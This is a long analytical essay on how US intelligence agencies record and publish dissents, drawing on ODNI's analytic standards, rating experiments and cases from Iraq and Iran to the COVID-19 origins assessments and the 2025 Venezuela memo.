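ODNI evaluates hundreds of papers a year with a rating scale that it does not appear to have made public. Tim van Gelder of the University of Melbourne's SWARM project, which builds software for group reasoning, describes the 26-page scale in a blog post. Two reviewers rate a paper as poor, fair, good or excellent on each standard and discuss their ratings until they agree. A third reviewer then checks the result. The reviewers add written comments and enter the ratings in a database.

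The eighth standard, on accuracy, has different labels: "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned". These describe how an analyst expressed a judgment, presumably because a reviewer usually can't yet know whether it is correct. A paper can therefore do well on the accuracy standard and still be wrong. For example, the 2002 estimate wrongly stated, without any condition, that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons".

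Marcoci and colleagues, who worked with the SWARM project, ran what they believed were the first published tests of the standards. They wanted to know whether different people would rate the same paper similarly, and whether those ratings would match the opinions of experienced judges.

In their first experiment, 41 postgraduate students in London used a simplified version of the scale to rate 27 reports. The reports were solutions to six invented reasoning problems, each of which contained all the information needed to solve it. The students had about half an hour to study the scale and received no other training. Three students rated each report.

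The experimenters measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 1, where anything below 0.4 counts as poor. Agreement was 0.29 when they added up the ratings, and roughly zero when they used a stricter method, in which a report needed high marks for evidence and reasoning to get a high overall grade. The students' scores correlated only weakly with the experienced judges' opinions, at 0.29 for the summed ratings and 0.26 for the stricter method.

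In the second experiment, 36 other students first practiced in groups of two or three. Each group spent 45 minutes reading a problem and a report and agreeing on how to rate it. The students then worked alone on 13 of the original reports.

| Result | No practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among three raters, simple scoring | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Agreement among three raters, stricter scoring | About 0 | 0.49 |
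| Correlation with experienced judges, simple scoring | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Correlation with experienced judges, stricter scoring | 0.26 | 0.51 |

Marcoci and colleagues call their findings cautiously optimistic and point out that ODNI's own reviewers have far more training than these students. After practice, the students agreed more closely about whether a report expressed uncertainty properly and included alternatives. They agreed no more closely than before about its description of sources, its logic or the accuracy of its judgments, which are arguably more important.

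The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The experimenters chose the 13 reports because students had disagreed about them most in the first experiment, and extreme results tend to be less extreme when a test is repeated. Students who had practiced together then rated the same report, so they may have agreed partly because their group had settled on an idea of what "good" meant that another group might not share. The samples were also tiny, and the range of statistical uncertainty for the agreement figure of 0.61 ran from slightly below zero to 0.89.

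The experienced judges were also not entirely independent. They belonged to the SWARM team, had spent a long time on the problems, and had tested the software people used to write the reports. ODNI's own research agency paid for the work.

The experiments have a more basic limitation as evidence about dissents, because they left out the seventh standard, which tells analysts to report disagreement between agencies. The experimenters omitted it because it also asks whether a paper explains changes from earlier analysis, and their invented problems had no earlier analysis. The experiments therefore provide some evidence about whether reviewers can recognize analysis of alternatives, but none about whether they can recognize an adequate account of a dissent.

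### Van Gelder's objections

Van Gelder thinks the rating scale contains much accumulated wisdom but doubts that it measures quality well. In a later study by his group, individual raters agreed poorly with one another, but combined ratings from three people were reasonably reliable. That supports ODNI's practice of using three reviewers. However, some raters said the scale encouraged them to tick boxes.

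A reviewer can check whether a paper has a paragraph headed "Alternatives" much more easily than whether the paragraph considers the right ones. To judge that, as van Gelder points out, the reviewer would have to work out the plausible alternatives, their assumptions and their likelihood independently, which may be as much work as writing the paper. If reviewers reward papers that only appear to consider alternatives, analysts will learn to write them. Analysts may also have a career incentive to do so, because in the 2022 law that required yearly training, Congress also told the agencies to report how they take compliance into account in promotions and bonuses.

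Several standards also combine separate tasks. Van Gelder's example is the first, which covers both sources and methods, so a reviewer has to give one grade to a paper that describes its sources carefully but omits its methods. The seventh has the same fault. If an analyst explained perfectly how a judgment had changed since last year but did not mention that the Energy Department rejects it, the single grade would not show which part was missing.

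Adding the grades together can also hide a serious flaw. Eight of the nine standards carry up to three points each, for a maximum of 24. A paper with excellent marks on seven of them and a zero for logic would score 21, or 88 percent, even though nobody should rely on it. ODNI could require a minimum grade for logic, but in the student experiments the stricter scoring method, with such rules, usually produced less agreement between raters. This objection applies only if ODNI calculates totals, and van Gelder does not know whether it does.

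### Do the techniques for generating alternatives work?

ODNI also requires analysts to use "reasoning techniques and practical mechanisms that reveal and mitigate bias". This has encouraged structured analytic techniques, set procedures in which analysts write out their reasoning so that colleagues can check it. In one, analysis of competing hypotheses, an analyst lists the possible explanations and the evidence, marks the evidence inconsistent with each explanation, and favors the explanation with the least evidence against it. In another, devil's advocacy, a manager assigns someone to argue against the prevailing view.

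The idea predates the directive. According to Marchio, an effort to make devil's advocacy a regular part of analysis began in the aftermath of the October 1973 Arab-Israeli war.

There is little good research on whether such techniques help. As Marcoci and colleagues report, Stephen Coulthart (2017) looked for studies of 12 techniques recommended in a US government handbook. He found 45, which covered only six of the techniques. Three of the six had credible research behind them, and only one had consistently worked in experiments. The government therefore recommended most of the techniques without good evidence that they work, though the other 11 may still work.

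Welton Chang and colleagues (2018; also summarized by Marcoci and colleagues) see reasons to expect some techniques to do harm. A procedure that corrects overconfidence may leave analysts underconfident. An analyst who has checked every piece of evidence against five hypotheses may also become too reluctant to say that one of them is clearly right.

Their other concern is that many techniques break one large judgment into several small ones, each of which can go wrong. If an analyst has a 90 percent chance of getting each of five steps right, and the conclusion depends on all five, the chance of making no errors is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 percent. The main counterargument is that writing the steps down gives colleagues a chance to catch the errors. Experiments are needed to test whether they catch enough of them.

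An agency that dissents stakes its reputation on its view, as INR did with its 2002 footnote. Someone assigned to play devil's advocate or write a required alternative has no such stake, and colleagues who know the advocate is playing a part can easily discount the argument. But an advocate can challenge a belief that every agency holds, which was needed when they all wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical weapons.

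### Are the judgments more accurate?

Fingar claimed that data on thousands of papers showed that "in aggregate, we're getting better". He had good grounds if he meant that analysts were following the standards more closely. But a rise in scores could also mean that analysts had learned what reviewers wanted. And since ODNI introduced the standards along with new training, rotations and closer cooperation between agencies, it would be hard to tell which caused any improvement.

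Marcoci and colleagues identify three assumptions behind ICD 203: that reviewers apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture good reasoning, and that good reasoning produces more accurate judgments. Their experiments test the first two, with the weaknesses described above, but not the third. They quote the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who wrote in 2011 that the intelligence community had placed "a massive institutional bet" on the third assumption.

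Kent thought it almost impossible to say how accurate estimates were, and others have repeated his reasons. A single event cannot refute a probability, since something "unlikely" should happen now and then, and every question is different. But the likelihood bands in ICD 203 allow a test if someone collects enough judgments. Of 100 events that analysts called "likely", between 55 and 80 should occur. If 95 occurred, the analysts were too cautious, and if 40 occurred, they were too sure. Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser have argued that the usual objections to scoring estimates can be at least partly overcome, and Marcoci and colleagues find their argument convincing.

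Such a test would still not isolate how much analyzing alternatives improves accuracy. To measure that, ODNI would need to compare similar judgments from papers with and without a serious analysis of alternatives, and see which were right more often. Comparing dissimilar judgments would be misleading, because analysts are told to include alternatives especially when a question is uncertain, so the papers with alternatives would contain the harder questions.

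Including an alternative can be useful even when it doesn't improve accuracy. A paper that adds "here is what would change our minds" to "probably rockets" may be no more accurate, but an official who reads it will know what to watch for.

Other critics think Congress reformed the wrong people. The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that decision-makers make the worst mistakes in most famous intelligence failures, and that better procedures for analysis can bring only marginal gains. John Gentry, a critic of ODNI's reforms, lists six ways a state can fail to protect itself from surprise. Only two concern analysis, and he argues that neither explains Pearl Harbor or the September 11 attacks. The Iraq dissents partly support these critics, since the White House knew about the tubes dispute and went ahead anyway. But analysts failed to tell the White House that the evidence for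 chemical weapons rested on an assumption about trucks.

One exchange about Curveball, the source for Iraq's supposed mobile biological laboratories, shows how the two problems combined. The only American intelligence official who had met him warned the CIA about his credibility. The deputy chief of the agency's Iraq task force replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said or didn't say". He added that they owed somebody "a sentence or two of warning" if the official honestly had reservations. Under the first standard of ICD 203, which covers source credibility, that warning should now appear in any paper that relies on a source like him.

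## How have split judgments been reported since 2007?

When ODNI (2007) released the key judgments on Iran, it promised to explain why agencies differed and to display the differences prominently. The agencies have since declassified several papers on which they disagreed. The disagreements appear in very different forms, from a short parenthesis to a paper with no main judgment, and readers learned much more from some papers than from others.

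### Iran, 2007

The Iran estimate opened by stating with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in 2003. A later parenthesis, reprinted in World Politics Review's *NIE on Iran's Nuclear Weapons*, added that the Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council (NIC) had only moderate confidence that this was a halt to "Iran's entire nuclear weapons program". They accepted that the known work had stopped but were less sure that the agencies knew about all of it.

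Readers could see from the parenthesis who doubted which part of the judgment. The only reason it gave was "intelligence gaps discussed elsewhere in this Estimate". That discussion was secret, so the public could not tell how large the gaps were.

Few people noticed the parenthesis anyway. In 2005 the agencies had judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2007). Treverton writes that reporters therefore wanted to know why the government had been wrong for two years.

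Senior intelligence officials were still repeating the main judgment in early 2012. In 2015 the UN's nuclear inspectors concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003 and that some work had continued afterward. The Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council were right to allow for that possibility, though the later work fell well short of a program.

Stephen Hadley, President Bush's national security adviser, later suggested tying statements of confidence to consequences. He imagined a pie chart of everything officials wanted to know about Iran, with larger slices for more important questions, so uranium enrichment would have had a larger slice than weapons design. A chart like this could also show officials whether a dissent concerned an important question, which a confidence level cannot.

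### Russia and the 2016 election

In January 2017, ODNI published an assessment by the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. The three agencies agreed that Vladimir Putin had ordered a campaign to undermine faith in the election and damage Hillary Clinton. They also agreed that he had "aspired to help" Donald Trump's chances, but with different levels of confidence: "CIA and FBI have high confidence in this judgment; NSA has moderate confidence."

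That sentence is short and hard to misread, but it gives no reason for the difference. Admiral Michael Rogers, the NSA's director, explained it four months later, telling senators that this judgment did not have the same depth of sourcing as the others. Without that explanation in January, an official might have attributed the word "moderate" to the NSA's caution and not known to ask about the sources.

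In July 2025 the CIA published a review of how the assessment was written. The CIA had less than a week to draft the assessment and less than two days to coordinate it with other agencies. Agency heads were unusually involved, and the NIC saw the final draft only hours before publication. The reviewers concluded that the judgment about helping Trump had not merited high confidence.

They also disclosed that two senior managers in the CIA center responsible for Russia had urged the director, John Brennan, to remove that judgment, arguing that it was weakly supported and unnecessary. The published sentence gives one confidence level for the whole CIA, so readers could not tell that these managers had more serious doubts than the NSA.

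John Ratcliffe, the CIA director who released the review, was a Trump appointee and had long criticized the assessment, which is a reason to read the review with some care. But his reviewers did not reject the assessment as a whole. In 2020 a bipartisan Senate Intelligence Committee report had found the split in confidence justified and properly presented. The two findings are compatible because the senators examined whether the agencies had reported their disagreement fairly, while the CIA's reviewers examined which side had the better argument.

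The New York Times and the Associated Press credited the assessment to all seventeen agencies then in the intelligence community, and corrected this in June 2017. INR had taken no part in the assessment, so readers could not infer its view from the lack of an INR dissent.

### One officer's view of China in 2020

The best-explained dissent in any of these papers came from one person, the national intelligence officer for cyber issues, who is a member of the NIC. In an assessment of the 2020 election, declassified in March 2021, the agencies judged with high confidence that China had considered trying to influence the outcome but had not done so. The officer disagreed. The key judgments mention his view in one sentence, and a box headed "Minority View" explains it.

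He thought, with moderate confidence, that China had taken at least some steps to hurt Trump's chances, mainly through social media and official statements. He agreed with his colleagues that Beijing cared most about countering American policies it disliked, and that nothing suggested it had tampered with the voting process. But he gave more weight than they did to signs that Beijing wanted Trump to lose and had increased its efforts over the summer.

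Much of the dispute described in the box was about a definition. The assessment's definition of "election influence" included indirect attempts to affect an election. The officer thought some of China's messages met that definition, while most analysts thought they were meant to affect policy. More intelligence about the messages might not have settled the dispute.

Unlike John Horton in 1984, a council officer could now put his own view in print, but the box could not show how much support he had. Ratcliffe, then Director of National Intelligence, disagreed with the assessment even though it was formally his. In a January 2021 letter, he sided with the officer and alleged that CIA managers had pressed analysts to withdraw their support for the minority view.

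Ratcliffe relied partly on a report by the analytic ombudsman, Barry Zulauf, who found that China analysts and Russia analysts had applied different standards to similar behavior. Some of the China analysts seemed reluctant to have their work used to support policies they opposed. Zulauf also found that officials had delayed or distorted analysis of foreign election influence for political reasons. The box explains the officer's reasoning very well but omits these conditions, in which the other analysts had formed their judgments.

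### The origins of COVID-19

The agencies have reported their disagreement over the origins of COVID-19 in three formats. FDD (2021), a Washington think tank, reports that in May 2021 two agencies leaned toward natural infection from an animal, one leaned toward a laboratory accident, and most thought they had too little information. President Biden asked them to try again within 90 days. ODNI (2021) published the main points of the new assessment on August 27 and the full declassified text in October.

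ODNI's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* gives no main judgment on the virus's origin, so it has no dissents on that question. All the agencies considered both infection by an animal and a laboratory-associated incident plausible. Four unnamed agencies and the NIC thought, with low confidence, that an animal most likely infected the first person. One unnamed agency thought, with moderate confidence, that a laboratory-associated incident was the most likely cause. Three agencies could not choose between the two explanations.

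The assessment then gives the arguments for each side. Analysts who favored a natural origin pointed out that earlier coronavirus outbreaks had started in animals, and that Chinese officials appeared not to have known about the virus before the outbreak. They also noted that many more hunters, farmers and traders than laboratory workers have regular contact with wild animals.

Analysts who favored a laboratory incident stressed that the Wuhan Institute of Virology had studied coronaviruses under what they considered inadequate safety precautions. The first recorded clusters of cases were all in Wuhan, but the closest known relatives of the virus in bats came from Yunnan, a distant province. Researchers bringing samples back from Yunnan were a plausible way for the virus to have reached the city.

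An annex explains how the agencies reached these positions. At a two-day meeting in June, analysts checked each intelligence report against both explanations. Most reports fitted both, and the analysts did not find the rest credible, so the agencies could read the same reports and disagree. The council then held a Team A/Team B debate in which, unlike in 1976, participants tried to strengthen both arguments.

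The assessment also lists what would help settle the question. Evidence that the earliest patients worked in the animal trade would point to a natural origin, and evidence that a Wuhan laboratory had the virus, or a very close relative, before the outbreak would point to an accident. The agencies thought they would probably need China's cooperation to get either.

An official who read all this would have understood the disagreement better than a reader of the 2002 Iraq estimate understood the dispute over aluminum tubes. But the assessment did not name the agencies. The FBI's director later made public that the FBI was the one agency with moderate confidence. A reader who knew that could have asked what the FBI had seen that the others had not. The assessment attributes the split to "differences in how agencies weigh intelligence reporting and scientific publications", which is too general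 for anyone to check.

A 2023 law required the director to declassify information about the Wuhan institute. The resulting report, ODNI (2023), named some of the agencies but left out their confidence levels. The Department of Energy and the FBI favored a laboratory incident, "although for different reasons". The CIA and one unnamed agency were undecided, and the council and four unnamed agencies still favored a natural origin.

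The report does not give the Department of Energy's reasons or the FBI's, so readers cannot tell how much weight to give their agreement. The agreement would make a laboratory incident more likely if each agency had found separate evidence that the other also accepted, but it would count for much less if each thought the other's evidence was poor.

In January 2025 the CIA, previously undecided, assessed "with low confidence" that a research-related origin of COVID-19 was more likely than a natural one, and said that both remained plausible. William Burns, the outgoing director, had asked its analysts for a clear determination, according to KSL's *CIA now says COVID-19 'more likely' to have come from lab*. His successor, John Ratcliffe, released the result two days after being sworn in, CBS News reported. Fortune (2025) reported that the conclusion came from fresh analysis of existing intelligence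 rather than from new intelligence.

The table combines the published assessments with later disclosures about which agency was which.

| Agency | August 2021 | June 2023 | January 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | Natural, low confidence | Natural, confidence not given | No new statement | No new statement found |
| Four unnamed agencies | Natural, low confidence | Natural, confidence not given | No new statement | No new statement found |
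| FBI | Laboratory, moderate confidence (unnamed at the time) | Laboratory, confidence not given | No new statement | No new statement found |
| Energy Department | Undecided (unnamed at the time) | Laboratory, confidence not given (low, according to press reports) | No new statement | No new statement found |
| CIA | Undecided (unnamed at the time) | Undecided | Laboratory, low confidence | Laboratory, confidence not mentioned |
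| One other unnamed agency | Undecided | Undecided | No new statement | No new statement found |

The CIA moved from "undecided" to "laboratory" when its analysts had the same evidence as before and a director who wanted an answer. An agency that leans slightly one way can honestly call itself undecided or report a low-confidence judgment, and the choice may depend on how hard its director pushes. The CIA's move therefore looks larger in a table than the change in its analysts' views may have been.

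### How low confidence turned into fact

Fortune explained that low confidence suggests the evidence is "deficient, inconclusive or contradictory". Other outlets were less careful. The Daily Mail's headline announced that the CIA "now says Covid DID come from Chinese lab", and Science Feedback, a fact-checking group, judged that this misrepresented the agency. A milder case was the Wall Street Journal's 2023 headline on the Energy Department's change of view, which called a lab leak the most likely origin but left out the low confidence, mentioned only in the article.

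The Washington Times (2025) quoted the CIA's statement accurately, including the words "low confidence". But its opening sentence said that CIA analysts now believed the virus had more than likely begun inside the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The statement refers only to a "research-related origin". In 2021 the agencies counted an infection caught while sampling animals for research as a laboratory-associated incident. If the CIA was still using that definition, its judgment would also cover a scientist catching the virus from a bat in Yunnan.

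Officials later dropped the caveats themselves. In May 2026, the CIA objected to a Senate hearing on the subject, saying it had "already assessed" that COVID-19 "most likely originated from a lab leak". The Western Journal's *CIA Furious as Active Agent Testifies on Fauci's Enormous Role in COVID* quotes part of the agency's statement, and the quoted passage does not mention a confidence level.

The next month the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released documents about Anthony Fauci, the former head of the government's infectious disease institute. The title of her office's announcement, *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, presents a laboratory origin as settled. The accompanying text, in ODNI's *Press Releases 2026* (2026), describes the institute's research as "now widely viewed as the source" of the leak.

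Even U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group that has pursued records about a possible lab leak, said in *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe for* that the announcement went further than the documents appeared to show. Fauci has repeatedly denied misleading Congress or covering up the virus's origins. Çebi Demir (2026) reported in *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* that the agencies had still not reached a definitive conclusion.

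The office that issued the announcement is also responsible for the joint assessments. It has rules about expressing uncertainty in analysis, but nothing comparable seems to have restrained its press releases, which many more people read.

The witness at the May hearing was James Erdman, a CIA officer who had led the director's investigation into the pandemic's origins. Reason's *Whistleblower Tells Congress the CIA Illegally Spied on White House Officials Investigating* (2026) reports his allegations that the CIA had suppressed its analysts' view that the virus came from a laboratory and had retaliated against them. LatestLY's *CIA Whistleblower James Erdman Accuses Anthony Fauci of Influencing COVID-19 Origins Probe* quotes him as saying that six of seven technical experts had favored a lab leak in 2023 before "management changed the analytic line". The CIA called the hearing "dishonest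 political theater".

These are one man's allegations, which nobody has independently confirmed, but they show a weakness in reporting only each agency's overall position. The 2021 assessment stated that analysts within the three undecided agencies were divided, with some favoring each explanation and some considering both equally likely. The 2023 report stated only that the CIA and another agency were "unable to determine" the origin. If Erdman is right, that phrase described an agency whose experts mostly agreed with one another.

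### Unexplained health incidents

Starting in 2016, American diplomats and intelligence officers, first in Havana and then elsewhere, reported sudden headaches, dizziness and strange sounds. Some suspected that a foreign government was attacking them with a secret weapon. In March 2023, the NIC published the views of seven unnamed agencies. Five judged it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible, two with moderate-to-high confidence and three with moderate confidence. The other two judged it "unlikely", with low confidence.

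By January 2025 two agencies had changed their positions. One saw a "roughly even chance" that a foreign actor had used a new weapon or prototype to harm a small number of the people affected. The other saw a roughly even chance that a foreign actor had developed such a device, but thought it unlikely that anyone had used it in the reported incidents. Both agencies had low confidence in these judgments. The other five agencies still considered foreign involvement very unlikely.

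These papers separate likelihood from confidence more clearly than most. On the scale in the analytic standards, "very unlikely" and "roughly even" are at least 25 percentage points apart. The paper also distinguished between having a weapon and using it, which a count of five against two would have hidden. But because it didn't name the agencies, readers could not tell whether the two that changed their judgments were experts on such weapons or knew little about them.

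### The Venezuela memo

In March 2025 President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 law, to deport alleged members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. The act applies to an invasion or incursion by a foreign nation or government, and Trump claimed in his proclamation that the gang was acting at the direction of Nicolás Maduro's government.

The NIC examined that claim in a memorandum dated April 7. It judged that Maduro's government "probably does not have a policy of cooperating" with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States. Venezuelan security forces had treated the gang as a threat, and the gang was too decentralized for anyone to direct easily.

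FBI analysts agreed with this but assessed that some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate to the United States and used them as proxies there and in other countries. The memo attributes this view to reporting as of February 2024, so readers could see that the evidence was more than a year old. Most of the other agencies judged that reports of Venezuelan leaders directing or enabling the migration were not credible.

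The passage is a good example of a partial dissent because it shows that the FBI accepted the main judgment, where it disagreed with the others, and what it relied on. An official who wanted support for the proclamation could quote the FBI's sentence by itself, but anyone with the memo could see that the FBI had not endorsed the claim that Maduro was in charge.

While the council was working on the memo, Joe Kent, Gabbard's acting chief of staff, asked for rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", according to emails that the New York Times reported in May 2025. The council kept its main judgment. The government released the memo on May 5 in response to a public records request. About a week later Gabbard removed Michael Collins, the council's acting chair, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said she was ending the "weaponization and politicization"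 of intelligence.

The director can legally dismiss council members at will, and a director who believes that analysts are biased has a duty to act. But Gabbard's office did not publish evidence of bias in the memo, and the timing gave other analysts an obvious reason for caution. The FBI's dissent had been safe to write because it leaned toward the president's position. The people responsible for the main judgment were the ones at risk, and the right to dissent does not protect them.

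### Joint assessment in 2025 and 2026

A paper can show a split between agencies only if they write it together. The CIA stopped co-authoring the council's assessments in 2025, according to the Reuters story in The Straits Times. Relations between the agency and Gabbard's office had broken down after her office revoked the security clearances of current and former intelligence officials. The council, which had relied heavily on the CIA for analysis of Iran and Russia, was also losing staff.

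The CIA's reply that it "participates fully" and the ODNI official's reply that output is near its historical trend are both consistent with this. The CIA can comment on drafts and share intelligence without writing anything, as Reuters reported it was doing on some papers. The council can produce about as many assessments as usual while avoiding the hardest subjects. Five current and former officials said that none of the council's recent assessments had focused on the war in Iran. In 2007, fear of such a war helped prompt a full estimate.

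Most of Reuters' sources were anonymous, and nobody has published figures that would settle how far output fell. Two US officials said tensions between the CIA and Gabbard's office had subsided since she resigned in June 2026, but that the problems persisted. A US official conceded that Gabbard "did not utilise the NIC" and said that Jay Clayton, who became director in August, recognizes its value.

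When agencies publish separately, readers can miss disagreement between them. The CIA's COVID-19 statement of January 2025 gave the CIA's conclusion and confidence level, but omitted that the council and four other agencies had last reported the opposite view. A joint paper would have included those views alongside the CIA's.

Two former officials and one current official also told Reuters that some analysts now avoid writing anything at odds with the White House's views, for fear of retaliation. The officials did not name the subjects these analysts avoid. In Robert Carlin's day, agencies kept quiet because dissenting was unpleasant. If analysts now fear for their jobs as well, a paper without dissents is even weaker evidence that the agencies agree.

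Congress had less chance to notice because Gabbard's office briefly stopped sending it intelligence reports after the American strikes on Iran in June 2025, and again after US forces captured Maduro in January 2026. Her team had accused lawmakers of leaking. The office also stopped briefing lawmakers on election threats in 2025, but Clayton has since resumed those briefings.

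## How much weight should a reader give a dissent?

INR and the Energy Department were right about Iraq's aluminum tubes, but the Air Force was badly wrong in 1961 when it dissented to argue that the Soviets had more missiles than the estimate said. The published evidence doesn't show which outcome is more common. A non-exhaustive search found no study that systematically compares the dissents in declassified estimates with what later happened.

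### Attempts to keep score

The agencies have tried several times to score their main judgments. Between 1955 and 1962, Sherman Kent's office led reviews, called "validity studies", of more than 200 estimates. Marchio (2016), in *How Good Is Your Batting Average*, reports that most of these studies found the estimates broadly correct. But the studies gave no percentages, and Marchio could not find a common method for deciding whether a judgment was valid.

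In *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* (1969), Kent's deputy, Abbot Smith, wrote that he had tried to calculate an overall accuracy score for the estimates and found it impossible. The estimates issued since 1950 contained at least 25,000 judgments, most of them too easy to deserve credit. Analysts could not check many of the others, because they never learned the facts or because the judgment described what would follow from an event that never happened. Smith mentioned that many estimates carried dissents but did not say how often the dissenters were right. He also observed that senior readers tend to judge all estimates by the two or three that matter most to them.

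In *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* (2014), Friedman and Zeckhauser knew of no public system for scoring US estimates. Two years later, Marchio reported that ODNI had begun to check the accuracy of key judgments in its annual reviews. He did not mention a separate score for dissents.

Forecasts are much easier to score when analysts give numerical probabilities. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a probability, which appeared only in the internal version of their report. Two experts from outside the analysts' division later recorded whether each event had happened.

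One of their measures was the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 90 percent forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The analysts averaged 0.074. Someone who always gave the overall rate at which the events in the set happened would have scored 0.240.

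In Mandel and Barnes's study, 94 percent of the analysts' forecasts were on the correct side of 50 percent, meaning above it for events that happened and below it for events that didn't. The forecasts were also too cautious. Mandel and Barnes had to raise forecasts of 75 percent to 90 percent to match how often the events happened.

These results come from one division of one agency, and the main analysis left out the roughly 20 percent of numerical forecasts whose outcomes were ambiguous. When Mandel and Barnes gave those forecasts partial scores and included them, the average score worsened only slightly, to 0.090. The analysts did worse on harder questions, and agencies presumably dissent more often on those, so 94 percent is probably too high for disputed judgments.

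Researchers can also score forecasts expressed in words. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up study, converted terms such as "likely" into numbers for 2,013 forecasts and again found that they had good accuracy but were too cautious. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* applied a similar method to ten publicly available products, including the key judgments of two declassified national estimates, and found them reasonably accurate.

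Someone could therefore score dissents by comparing them with the judgments they reject. If the main judgment gives an event a 70 percent chance, a dissenting agency gives it 30 percent, and the event happens, the main judgment scores 0.09 and the dissent 0.49. Averages over a few hundred such pairs would show which side did better. But many dissents don't contain a rival forecast. INR's 2002 dissent on Iraq's nuclear program didn't, so a scorer would have to make up a probability for it.

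An agency can be wrong in most of its dissents and still be worth listening to, so even a complete record of how often its dissents were right would need careful reading. In an invented example, 90 of 100 main judgments are right, and an agency dissents from nine of those 90 and from five of the ten that are wrong. It is right in only five of its 14 dissents, or 36 percent. But a reader who sees the agency dissent can raise the estimated chance that the main judgment is wrong from 10 percent to 36 percent, which may justify another look before acting.

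### INR's reputation

INR is the agency best known for being right when others were wrong. A 2005 article in Washington Monthly credited it with better judgment than its larger rivals on Soviet forces in the 1950s, the Vietnam War and Iraq's nuclear program. Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism adviser who had also been a senior INR official, told the magazine that INR had the best record for accuracy of any intelligence-analysis organization.

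The Vox reporter Dylan Matthews described two more INR successes in an interview with Federal News Network. INR predicted an Arab attack on Israel a few months before the October 1973 war, and in 2022 it expected more effective Ukrainian resistance to Russia's invasion than most analysts did.

INR's failures get less attention than its successes. It dissented when the CIA concluded in the 1990s that China was selling M-11 missiles to Pakistan, and the CIA was right. INR also shared the other agencies' mistaken belief that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and it did not foresee the scale of the Tet offensive.

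Some of the successes are also less clear than they sound. Twardy's *State Department & Intelligence* (2022) quotes CNN as reporting that only one agency appeared to have predicted Ukraine's resistance accurately, but Matthews did not think INR was alone. Much of the praise for INR's work on Vietnam rests on an internal study whose two authors had both worked for INR on Southeast Asia, according to the National Security Archive's *State Department Intelligence in the Vietnam War*.

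Whether a dissent looks right can also depend on when it is judged. Washington Monthly counted North Korea as a success for INR because the CIA had expected an intercontinental missile test in the "near future" and none had taken place five years later. In July 2006 North Korea launched a long-range missile, which failed in flight. The launch made the CIA's warning look less foolish, but it did not prove INR wrong, because INR had said only that North Korea could threaten the United States within a decade if it abandoned its moratorium on tests.

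The larger difficulty is that people remember the dissents that turned out to be right. Congress investigated the Iraq estimate because its main judgment had failed, and the investigators then praised the agency that had objected. A dissent that turns out to be wrong doesn't usually lead to an investigation. Robert Carlin, the former INR division head, wrote in the Los Angeles Times (2005) that INR probably dissented in footnotes proportionally more often than any other intelligence agency, which would have given it more chances to be right. An agency that was right in ten of 50 dissents would be remembered for more successes than one that was right in four of five, even though its dissents were less reliable.

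Several people told Matthews that nobody really knows how INR compares with other agencies, because so much of their work is still classified. He also heard that INR rather enjoys dissenting. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest giving analysts special credit for challenges that prove correct, but warn that well-considered challenges can be hard to tell from contrarianism.

The experience of INR's analysts is a reason to expect the bureau to do well. According to Washington Monthly, in 2005 they had spent 15 years on average in the job, against about five at the CIA, and many had lived in the countries they studied. But the staff may have changed since then. The Steady State's *How the Secretary of State Degraded his Own Intelligence Agency*, an account by a former INR analyst, describes how the State Department's layoffs of July 2025 reached the bureau. INR's past successes justify reading its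 next dissent closely, but they are only weak evidence that the dissent is right.

### Why counting agencies misleads

Counting the agencies on each side works only if they reached their views separately. Readers may be tempted to count when they have no record of who is usually right.

Suppose four agencies accept a claim and two reject it. Before hearing from any of them, a reader gives the claim even odds, or 1 to 1. Each independent view in favor doubles the odds, and each independent view against halves them. The factor of two is invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and real evidence can be much stronger or weaker.

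To find the new odds, the reader doubles the original odds for each separate view in favor and halves them for each one against. Odds of 4 to 1 mean four chances in five, or 80 percent.

| How the agencies reached their views | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All six worked independently | (2 × 2 × 2 × 2) ÷ (2 × 2) = 4 to 1 | 80% |
| The four in favor rely on one analysis, and the two against worked independently | 2 ÷ (2 × 2) = 1 to 2 | 33% |
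| Each side relies on one analysis | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 to 1 | 50% |

The count is four to two in every row, but the claim goes from very likely to probably false. An agency that repeats another's analysis doesn't change the odds. Most real cases fall between these rows, because agencies usually share some evidence and add some of their own.

The agencies also split four to two over the aluminum tubes, and those on each side did not form their views entirely independently. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency made the majority's case, and the CIA drew confidence from the Army's rocket specialists. On the dissenting side, INR relied on the Energy Department's centrifuge experts but added a few points of its own.

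A reader might count two separate views for centrifuges, the CIA's and the Army's, and one against, Energy's. INR adds between zero and one more view against, depending on how much its own points are worth. With the same invented factor, the probability that the tubes were for centrifuges is then between 50 and 67 percent, well below the 80 percent from a simple count.

The Army's analysts, however, did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket that matched the tubes. If the reader therefore gives their opinion no weight, the range falls to 33 to 50 percent. The match itself should have lowered it much further. Officials might have discovered this gap in the Army's knowledge by asking which rockets its analysts had compared with the tubes, but not by counting agencies.

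### Questions to ask about a dissent

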